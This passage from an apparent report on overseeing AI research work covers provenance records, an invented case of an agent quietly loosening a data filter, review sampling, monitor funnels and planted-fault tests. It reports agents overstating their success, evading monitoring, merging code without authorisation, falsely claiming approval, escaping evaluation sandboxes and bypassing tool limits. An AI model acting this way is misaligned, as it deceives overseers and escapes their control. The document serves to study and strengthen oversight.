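| in-toto | A signed record of each step, and a way to check that the expected parties did the steps in the expected order | Whether a step was a good idea |
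| SLSA | A format for recording how someone built a program, with graded levels of protection | The work that led to the source code |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A signature over all of a model's files | How the developer trained the model |

Model signing is the newest of the four. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the signing tool for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. According to the package description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, verification first checks the signature, then rehashes the model's files and compares the hashes with the signed ones. The tool can also record each signing in the public log of Sigstore, a free signing service. Google (2025) recommends using the log because it stops a distributor from giving different users different versions of a model without anyone noticing.

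Inside a company, a signature like this would prove that the model on sale is the one an executive approved, but it wouldn't help explain a strange test score. The in-toto and SLSA frameworks come closer because they cover the steps before release, recording who performed each build or release step and on which inputs. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that they don't capture the much finer stream of events when an AI system helps write the code.

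Research teams already record a lot about their training runs, using programs called experiment trackers. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that these records are typically unauthenticated, so they are useful to colleagues but poor evidence in a dispute. Many frameworks also use their own formats, which makes it hard to join the records into one graph, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025). One response is *yProv4ML* (2025), a library that saves training records in the W3C PROV format.

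### What detailed records cost

Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, combines several of these standards. It hashes each step's inputs and outputs and signs a record of the step. Each record also includes the hashes of the records behind its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. The software runs in a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator should not be able to alter. Atlas made training less than 8% slower in their tests, which adapted fairly small existing models. They describe the performance results as preliminary and say this protection is harder to extend to the graphics chips that do most of the computation in large training runs.

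FG-Trac, the system Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, records whether each example in a dataset was used for training or testing and when the model used it. It stores these records privately and publishes only their Merkle root, on a blockchain.

FG-Trac can also estimate how far one training example affected the model's answer to another. For every example there is a gradient, which gives the direction in which the example would push the weights. The estimate compares two gradients at several sets of saved weights and adds up the results:

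influence of j on i = Σ (gradient for i at saved weights c) · (gradient for j at saved weights c)

where the sum runs over the chosen sets c. A positive number means that training on j helped with i. In one test, a picture of a deer scored between about 9 and 12 for its effect on other deer pictures, and about −1.6 on frogs, cats and horses. An investigator could use such scores to look for the documents behind a suspiciously good answer.

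With FG-Trac, each pass through a dataset of 60,000 small images took less than 2% longer, and the log reached about 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, or about 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, a log for ten billion documents, each used once, would take up two terabytes, which is little storage for a company that trains large models.

Calculating influence would take much more computation than logging. Chen, Liu and Fayek report that training took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long on two medical datasets, which they attribute to logging each batch and storing gradients. Each pass originally took only a fraction of a second, so the ratio may be lower in longer runs. Comparing one answer with every training example requires a fresh gradient for each example at each set of saved weights. With ten sets, that is roughly ten more passes through the data, and a large language model may make only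 one pass during training. A company could log how it used every document and calculate influence only for a small group of suspect documents.

The dataset listed for a run may also differ from the data it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can show which datasets were eligible, from cryptographic proofs of which batches went into training. For an internal investigation, a log that the training software writes automatically is usually enough.

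### What an approval record should hold

Most of these systems record what happened to files and say little about the people who approved the work. In the scenario from the start of this section, the trail will lead to a change an agent made to a data filter, which an engineer approved. A useful record of her approval might look like this:

| Item | What the record contains | What an investigator can check |
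|---|---|---|
| Version approved | Hashes of the old and new filter code | Whether the code that ran is the code she approved |
| Evidence shown | The agent's summary and 42 passed tests | Whether she could have seen the fault |
| Approver | Her name and login, separate from the agent's | Whether a person made the decision |
| Time taken | 50 seconds between opening the request and approving it | Whether she had time to read the change |
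| AI summary relied on | Its full text and the model that wrote it | Whether the summary misled her |

The exact version matters because an approval can become outdated even if no one changes the approved work. *EA-Graph* (2026), a paper on how coding agents keep track of verified work, describes a program that someone had checked against a reference. When one value in the reference later changes, the old result becomes wrong, even though the program still compiles and no file is missing. Notes usually show where someone checked a claim, but not which version they checked it against. The engineer's record should therefore include hashes of the code, the test questions and any report she saw.

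The records should also keep the agent's summary separate from the test results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping observations, such as a test result or a file's hash, apart from a model's interpretation of them. If both are in one "message" field, a later reader may mistake the agent's opinion for computer output. Separating them is trivial and lets the investigator check a claim such as "the new filter is equivalent" against what the tests covered.

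Chan and colleagues suggest adding their survey on AI in high-stakes decisions to existing sign-offs, such as those for training runs. The approver might indicate whether an AI system supplied the options, wrote the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. People may understate how much they relied on AI, so it is useful to compare their answers with a log of what they opened.

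The length of time an engineer had a report open can show that they didn't study it, but not that they did. Nobody can study a 30-page report in 50 seconds, while an engineer who had it open for an hour may have been away from their desk.

### Tracing a suspicious score back to a data filter

The reasoning test in this invented case has 1,000 questions. The previous model got 61% right and the new one gets 74%, while scores on similar tests have risen by only a point or two. The investigator starts with the record of the test. The questions and the scoring code have the same hashes as last time, so neither has changed, and the only difference is the saved weights.

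The investigator traces the weights to the training run. The run's code and settings match those of the previous run, but the dataset has a different hash. The investigator then looks at the filtering job that produced the dataset and finds that the raw text is unchanged and the filter code is new.

An agent had changed the filter three weeks earlier, after an engineer asked for it to be faster. The old filter removed any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question. The new one removes a document only if it contains a whole question, word for word. It runs ten times faster and passed all 42 tests because every leaked question in them was an exact copy. The summary called the two versions equivalent. The approval record shows that the engineer viewed the summary and test results for 50 seconds and never received a report on overlap.

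The investigator now has a suspected cause but no proof. She runs the old filter on the same raw text and finds that it removes documents containing parts of 400 test questions. She then scores those questions separately from the other 600. The new model gets 368 of the 400 right (92%) and 372 of the 600 (62%). The old model scored about 61% on each group, so the 400 questions are not easier than the rest, and the real improvement is about one point.

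She then follows the same graph's links forward from the new filter to find where else the fault went. Three things need another look: another dataset, a smaller model trained on it, and a memo that cited the 74% to argue for wider internal use.

Some tools could shorten the search. *TraceCoder* (2026), for instance, labels each changed line of code with the test failure that prompted it, so when a benchmark gets worse, someone can see which earlier repairs touched the code involved. These labels wouldn't have helped much here, because the agent was responding to a request for speed and no test had failed.

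The investigation also depends on someone suspecting a problem. A 13-point jump attracts attention, but if 30 questions had leaked instead of 400, the score would have risen by about one point. Everyone would probably have taken that for progress, and no one would have read the record, even though it fully documented the cause.

### Comparing defects by level of review

Records from many approvals can also show whether review is working. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight-effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company would randomly sample its AI-made work, including pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of training-run monitoring. For each item, it would record the kind of human review, how much AI assisted the reviewer, and any defects, including their severity and when they were found. It would then compare the share of defective items, and how long the defects went unnoticed,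 at each level of review.

A simple comparison can easily mislead, because people tend to look harder at risky work. Suppose a company counts the defects that turned up after approval in 2,000 AI-made changes:

| Type of change | Quick look | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 15 of 1,500 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| High-risk | 25 of 100 (25%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| All | 40 of 1,600 (2.5%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |

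Careful review does better than a quick look within each type of change, and much better for high-risk changes, even though it appears to do worse in the bottom row. A company could get a cleaner answer by randomly choosing which changes get extra review on top of the usual amount.

A company can't carry out these retrospectives unless it knows which work AI did. Bodkin and colleagues had to infer this from labels and branch names. Inside a company, the software that runs the agents could tag their output automatically. Mixed work is harder to tag, since an engineer may rewrite half of what an agent produced. Chan and colleagues mention a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. They rank the retrospectives as the most demanding of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

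The results would still leave out defects that nobody has found. Existing tests and reviews may catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes, which would make AI-made work look cleaner than it is. It is also much easier to agree on what counts as a defect in code than in a scientific paper.

### Unreadable logs and watched employees

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a principle of auditability, under which authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, settings, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. These are sensible records to keep for an investigator, but there would be far too many for anyone to read routinely. If 50 agents each log 2,000 steps in a day, reading them at five seconds per step would take about 139 hours. People will have to search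 the records or choose which ones to read, and a graph helps by narrowing the search to those connected to one result.

Detailed logs can also record what nobody meant to keep, such as a password that an agent included in a command. A company that lets many people and agents search its logs could be giving them passwords to its own systems.

The approval record raises a different concern because it also shows how an employee spends her time. Chan and colleagues discuss software that would use AI to classify what is on researchers' screens and measure how much time they spend reviewing AI's work. They warn that staff may object on privacy grounds, and propose reporting only averages across all researchers. Averages are enough to show that review is getting faster, but an investigation needs individual records, which the company could keep locked until there is an incident. If managers use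 review times to judge performance, engineers will soon learn to leave the review window open so that their reviews appear to take longer.

Someone can also prevent actions from being logged. Chen, Liu and Fayek acknowledge that FG-Trac offers no protection against an operator who deliberately bypasses or suppresses logging before the system publishes the root. That operator could be an AI agent. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, so a company shouldn't let agents control the software that records their actions.

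### Changes that are harmless one at a time

A log of individual changes can be complete and correct but still hide a gradual shift. Suppose an agent adjusts a data filter 20 times, and each adjustment removes 2% of the remaining medical text. The reviewers' rule is to question any removal above 5%, so they approve every adjustment. After the twentieth, about a third of the medical text is gone.

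Casserini and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the 'Diff'*, call this kind of process "agentic entropy". Agents see only part of a codebase at a time, so they make changes that work locally but gradually move the whole codebase away from its intended design. In their example, a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue. The project's rules require all database requests to pass through one module, but the agent bypasses it to save time. The code passes its tests and runs faster, and the addition looks ordinary to a reviewer.

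One conceptual paper proposes giving the software a list of design rules in a form it can check, recording the agent's plans and actions, and drawing these as a graph that highlights conflicts with the rules. The paper doesn't measure how much drift occurs or how much the graph would catch. Its catalogue example is a single violation, which a reviewer who knew the rule could spot in the code. The example doesn't show how to detect 20 changes that each obey the rules.

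To detect gradual change, a company needs to compare the present state with a fixed starting point. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, recommends recording a baseline profile of behaviour, comparing the agent with it regularly, and raising an alert when the total deviation grows too large. For a data filter, the log could keep the January dataset's hash and a count of its contents by subject, so that someone can compare June with January instead of with May. The company would still have to think to count medical text before the filter removes it.

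### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the only record of why an agent did something. Casserini and colleagues rely on it. In their example, the agent's plan includes the decision to query the database directly, and their software compares that plan with the rules. Written reasoning has never been fully reliable, and it is becoming less complete.

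OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though OpenAI acknowledges that the measures behind this forecast are indirect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

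Companies should still save the reasoning, since it may contain an admission or a useful clue, but an investigation shouldn't depend on it. The investigator with the suspicious score used hashes, versions of the code, the approval record and a second run of the old filter, and she didn't need to know why the agent loosened the filter. Those records would help her much less if she had to decide whether the agent had loosened it on purpose.

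## How much can people learn by reviewing a sample?

People investigate when something looks wrong, such as a test score that jumps by 13 points. Most faults give no such warning, and nobody has time to read everything that agents produce. In review sampling, people examine part of the work and use it to judge the rest. Work outside the sample goes ahead without anyone's approval, so a sample acts as a human checkpoint only if a bad review result stops some of the work.

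### The chance of finding at least one fault

Suppose a share p of a team's changes is faulty, and a reviewer picks changes at random. The chance that one change is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n changes are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Her chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chosen level of confidence C, she needs

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

changes, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

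Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan their proposed comprehension audits. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, auditors need to examine 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If 25% would fail, nine audits are enough, and 17 raise the chance to 99%.

The size of the whole pile hardly matters. A random 45 changes reveal about as much about 100,000 changes as about 2,000, so a team whose agents produce eight times as much code can keep its sample the same size. (The number of faults nobody sees will still grow with the output.)

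These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only 60% of them, she will find a fault in just 3% of the changes, and she needs to review 76 changes instead of 45. The rest of this table uses the same adjustment.

| Share of items that are faulty | 90% confidence, all faults recognised | 95% confidence, all faults recognised | 90% confidence, 60% recognised | 95% confidence, 60% recognised |
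|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 38 | 49 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 76 | 99 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 191 | 249 |
| 1 in 50,000 | about 115,000 | about 150,000 | about 192,000 | about 250,000 |

The 2% row is close to the rates observed in real coding work. For the research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and around 2% a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Others merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. A person who carefully read 150 random sessions would very probably find an example of either behaviour.

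Human reviewers could not realistically do the 150,000 checks in the bottom row. At one minute each, they would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

A single disastrous change is even harder to catch. If one of 10,000 changes would ruin a safety test and people review 100 at random, there is a 1% chance that the sample includes it. Doubling the sample raises the chance to 2%. But if a tenth of all changes are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain about ten faulty ones, and even a reviewer who misses 40% of them will find about six. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a widespread decline in standards, but it is very unlikely to prevent a single catastrophic mistake.

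Finding a problem takes fewer items than measuring how common it is. If four of 17 audits fail, the observed failure rate is 24%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faults from 5% to 10%, a company would need to review about 435 items before the rise and 435 after. If a review of n items finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 300 changes, that is 1%, or 1.7% if the reviewer catches only 60% of faults.

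### Choosing what to read

A simple random sample can include too little of the work that matters most. If 200 of a month's 10,000 changes affect safety tests, a random 100 will include only two of them on average, and about one time in eight it will include none. Reviewers can avoid this with a stratified sample, where they divide the work into groups and draw some items from each, perhaps 30 from the safety tests and 70 from everything else.

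The reviewer then has to weight the results. If she finds faults in six of the 30 and two of the 70, the overall fault rate is about 3.2%, not 8%, because the safety tests make up only 2% of the changes.

A risk-directed sample consists of the changes that look most likely to be wrong. The clues might be an unusually quick approval, a change to monitoring code, or a high score from an automated reviewer. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 changes are faulty, and software flags 500 changes, including 60 of the faulty ones. A person who reads 100 flagged changes will see about 12 faulty ones, compared with about one in a random 100, so a risk-directed sample is much better for finding faults to fix. Bodkin and colleagues also expect auditors to rely on such clues when failures are uncommon.

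However, the other 40 faults are among changes that nobody will read. The software may also get worse at finding faults. If it still flags 500 changes but only 30 of them are faulty, the reviewer will see six faults instead of 12 and may conclude that the agents have improved. This is a realistic worry for any software that relies on agents' written reasoning, since Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening.

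So part of the sample has to stay random, however good the software seems. Only the random part gives an estimate of the fault rate that doesn't depend on how the software identifies faults. It can also turn up kinds of fault that the software wasn't designed to find. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors skip a contribution that seems low-risk, unless it came up in a random or stratified draw. They also want separate reports on sampled and targeted audits, because otherwise the failure rate would appear to rise whenever auditors got better at choosing weak contributions.

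Detecting that the software is failing takes a long time with a small random sample. In the invented case, reviewing 100 random unflagged changes a month adds up to 1,200 a year. A year's sample would contain about five faults before the software got worse and about nine afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A sample also represents only the pool it comes from, and that pool can be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside workers give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so none of it reached a review queue. Even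 a perfectly random sample from that queue would have missed the problem. Before trusting a sample, a company should check the list it draws from against an independent record, such as the total computing time its agents used.

### When one model did all the work

The formula also assumes that faults are independent, meaning that one faulty change doesn't make the next more likely to be faulty. That assumption is doubtful when people do the work, and much more doubtful when copies of one model do it. An agent that misunderstands a file format will probably make the same mistake in every file that uses it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. A mistaken instruction would then spread across all of those tasks.

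A sample can miss faults that cluster in a few agent sessions, even if it includes many changes. Suppose 5% of sessions go wrong, and every change in a bad session is faulty. A reviewer who reads one change from each of 45 sessions has a 90% chance of finding a fault. If she instead reads 15 changes from each of three sessions, her chance is only 14%, because reading more changes from the same session doesn't improve it. It is better to read a few changes from each of many sessions, using the provenance log to see which session each change came from.

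Even that won't help if the shared weakness hasn't caused any errors yet. A model might handle the current version of a data library correctly but misinterpret the next one. All of last month's changes would be sound, but every new data job would be wrong once the company updated the library. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence about work done after a change of model, tools or instructions, and people should start a new sample after each such change.

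One benefit of correlated errors is that finding one can lead to many others. If a reviewer finds a file that an agent misread, she can look up everything else produced in that session or under the same instructions.

Faults can be both extremely rare and tightly clustered. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's search identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. If each case took up one transcript, reviewers reading at random would have had to read about 254 million transcripts, more than half the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They might have found the problem with far less reading if they had sampled some tests from every supplier.

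Searching every transcript works well once reviewers know what to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several less serious behaviours, including the use of URL shorteners to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. A program can search all the transcripts, rather than a sample, for the names of those services.

But somebody has to think to search. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the first of the evaluation incidents happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

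### Anthropic's monitoring in August 2026

Anthropic uses software to select agent transcripts for review. IT之家 reports that monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, and that people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts selected each week. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's figures, adds that monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform alone.

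A block rate of 0.002% is one in 50,000, the rate in the bottom row of the table. Over a billion decisions, that is about 20,000 blocked actions in the month, or roughly 650 a day. People read about one in every 2,000 of the selected transcripts.

This is an enormous risk-directed sample. Unlike people reading at random, software can stop an action that occurs once in 50,000 times and pick out a few alarming transcripts from more than anyone could read. If the 50 transcripts regularly contain serious misbehaviour, Anthropic has learned something important. If even the most suspicious are harmless week after week, that is mildly reassuring, provided the software ranks them well.

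The figures do not show how often agents misbehave. The 50 transcripts are the ones the software ranked highest, so finding something serious in ten of them would not mean that a fifth of all transcripts, or even a fifth of the selected 100,000, contain something serious. The block rate is as ambiguous as the number of denials by OpenAI's Auto-review. If every block was justified, monitors that catch 90% of harmful actions would have let about 2,200 through in August, while monitors that catch half would have let through 20,000. But some blocks were presumably false alarms. Reviewing a random 100 of the blocked actions would show what share of the blocks were justified, to within about ten percentage points.

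The 100% figure means that a monitor examined every action Anthropic counted, but it may not have recognised every harmful one. The contractor exchanges also show that whole systems can fall outside a company's checks without the company noticing.

Anthropic could learn more from the same 50 weekly reviews by replacing ten of the top-ranked transcripts with ten drawn at random from all the others. Reviewers would then read 520 random transcripts a year. If they found no serious misbehaviour in those, the rate among the unselected transcripts would probably be below about 0.6%, or 1% if reviewers recognise only 60% of cases. Either limit is loose for a company with so many agents, but the present funnel, as described, gives no limit.

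Finding out what the monitors miss requires testing them on misbehaviour whose location is already known. Park lists this among the requirements for outside verification. Anthropic would publish how often its monitors detect known misbehaviour, and a third party would independently try to get past them.

### Planted faults

Airports have long used such tests on people. Many use a system called threat image projection to measure how well their security officers detect threats, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. The software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb or other threat into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Because the airport knows where each threat is, it can count how many the officers miss.

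An AI company could do the same with code review by adding a known fault to an occasional pull request. The loosened data filter from the invented investigation would be a good candidate, since it passed all its tests and had a summary describing it as equivalent to the old one. If reviewers find 30 of 50 such faults, the catch rate to use in the sampling formula is about 60%. If the same reviewers find real faults in 3% of a random sample, the true rate is probably nearer 5%.

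It takes a lot of planted faults to judge one person. An engineer who finds eight of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, a range too wide to tell a careless reviewer from an excellent one. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a 2005 study of airport officers, strongly recommends combining data for this reason. It also calls for a large library of images covering the full variety of prohibited items, and for attention to how difficult each image is. A weapon is harder to spot in a cluttered bag than in an empty one, and a fault is presumably harder to spot in 600 lines of code than in ten.

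A company would probably do better to measure whole teams and compare their results from month to month. It should also record how often reviewers reject sound work, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault.

Planted faults have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some of the airport images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A bug planted by an engineer might likewise stand out from the agent's code. If reviewers learn to recognise planted faults, they will catch them more often than real ones, and the company will underestimate how many real faults get through. Reusing faults that earlier reviews missed would help, although it tests only for kinds of mistake the company already knows about.

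Regularly planting faults may also improve reviewing, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the company has to make sure every planted fault is removed after the test, because a bug in a pull request, unlike Anthropic's planted commands, could do real damage. The software should remove the fault whatever the reviewer decides, and the provenance log should mark it as planted so that later investigators don't mistake it for a real one.

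Automated monitors need testing too, and Chan and colleagues propose exercises to find out whether a company's oversight systems would catch an AI system instructed to subvert the company's research. Such a test could show where Anthropic's funnel loses dangerous cases. Over a year, Anthropic might plant 100 transcripts of serious misbehaviour among the ordinary ones. If the software selected 80 of them, ranked 20 highly enough to reach a person, and people recognised 18 of those, the reviewers would be doing well. Extra training for them would achieve very little, because the ranking would have lost 60 transcripts before anyone could read them.

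## Do approvers understand what they approve, and can that be tested?

People who can spot misbehaviour in an agent's transcript mostly learned how by building and fixing systems themselves. Automation takes that practice away, as Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Bainbridge's examples came from industrial control rooms. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years only watching the automatic controls may have become a novice again, and he will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice.

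Slow reactions matter little in AI research, because a reviewer can usually take an hour over a pull request. The point about knowledge is more relevant. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, so engineers with more than a couple of years' experience learned the trade by writing code themselves, but newer engineers may not learn it that way.

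Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the job itself. A company installs an automatic system because it does the work better than a person, then asks a person to check it. If that person can't follow the system's individual decisions, they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators hardly ever practise on the job.

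### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this argument in a randomised experiment. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python every week for over a year but didn't know Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic, participants did a short warm-up and then had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct answer if asked, while the other worked without AI. Both groups then took a 25-minute quiz, without AI, that they had known about from the start.

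The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that worked by hand averaged 67% (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random participant who worked by hand would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

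Participants without AI made more mistakes with Trio, and Anthropic thinks they probably learned to debug by having to fix them. That fits Bainbridge's view that knowledge comes from use and feedback.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who handed over all of the coding were the fastest and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who relied on the assistant to debug their code, were the slowest and scored 24%. Two people who let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the researchers sorted people into them afterwards, so more curious or more able engineers may have asked better questions. But Anthropic notes that the pair who scored 86% worked in almost the same way as those who delegated everything, apart from the questions, so a company that looked only at the finished code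 could not have told the two groups apart.

The experiment measured what junior engineers had learned about something new a few minutes after they had used it. It provides little evidence about whether experienced researchers lose skills they already have, which was Bainbridge's main worry. The engineers used an assistant in a sidebar, not an agent that works alone for hours. An approver who receives an agent's finished work may learn even less, but the experiment didn't test that.

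Good results with AI can also give a false impression of what someone could do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, participants' performance with AI overstated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for help went on to solve 3.42 puzzle items a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. (People who struggle are more likely to ask for help, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.)

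Some developers report the opposite. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% said they had taken on work that was previously beyond them, and some had learned new skills with AI. This is consistent with the experiment, in which several ways of using AI were associated with good quiz scores. The survey does not show how many of those developers could now find a fault in that work unaided.

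### What expertise still adds

If AI slows learning, that matters because people still seem to need expertise to direct it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale, regardless of job title. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

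Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or committed code. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
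| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a working grasp of a subject provides most of the benefit of expertise. But a user can succeed by this measure and still miss a serious fault. The loosened data filter in the invented investigation would have counted as a verified success, since it passed its tests and went into use.

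The expertise ratings are also slightly circular. Claude based them on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert.

Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice, so people who are good at directing an agent have more to check per instruction. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they would need to understand many decisions they hadn't made.

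The two Anthropic studies cover people in different situations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data mostly cover people who already have the relevant skills, while learning experiments mostly cover people still acquiring them. One person can be in both situations, since a senior engineer using an unfamiliar library is learning again. This happens all the time in AI research. An engineer whose agents make the first attempt at every new method could keep her old expertise but never develop any in the methods she now approves.

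Hiring may add to the problem. In The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, Jack Clark says Anthropic is hiring more people with a lot of experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before". That makes sense for one company in one year, but if the whole industry skips entry-level hires, fewer people will get the years of practice that produce such intuition.

### Accounts from inside the companies

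Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have described losing track of their own work. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, has worked on AI for over fifteen years and was an early developer of Lean, a program for checking proofs. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026), he writes that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote a fuller version of the text, which adds that researchers increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on.

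An Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks for no reason they can see, and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the participants worried about losing skills and working less with each other.

These people know the work better than any outsider, and an Anthropic employee has no obvious reason to make up such a day. But their accounts don't show how common this feeling is among researchers. Selsam was also writing to warn the public about AI, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. And someone who feels lost may understand more than a colleague who feels fine, so a company would have to test people to find out whether they understand what they approve.

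### A minimum level of understanding

Any such test needs a standard. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person must understand about a task to oversee it meaningfully. They divide it into three abilities:

- verification, or finding what is wrong with an output that looks plausible
- reconstruction, or working out the reasoning behind it under time pressure, without an AI summary
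- boundary awareness, or recognising when evidence is missing and the work should stop

Strength in one aspect of understanding can't make up for weakness in another. For example, an engineer might explain a data filter perfectly and still fail to notice that nobody had given her the overlap report.

People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A developer can forget a programming language's syntax, but she has to know what must always be true of the program, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this knowledge without AI help, for example by asking her to diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past incident. One sign that a team has fallen below the threshold is that its members can only hand the problem back to the AI when something breaks.

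Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They argue that routine work hides the loss because the AI fills the gaps until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper with no data of its own, and they don't explain how to find the threshold. Oversight might equally well decline gradually as people forget more. A company would still need to set a minimum level of understanding, but it couldn't assume that everyone who met it could approve work safely.

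If someone can't meet the standard, Lin and colleagues recommend changing how that person works with the AI, narrowing their role, or moving responsibility to someone who can meet it, rather than counting their continued approval as oversight.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. They audit "contributions", pieces of research that change the company's products or its beliefs, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset or a finished experiment. A single contribution may include hundreds of code edits across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results must be able to explain it, however much of it AI did. They don't each have to know everything, but at least one of them must know each important aspect.

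How much they need to know depends on the subject. The questions below are about the invented data filter.

| Depth required | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
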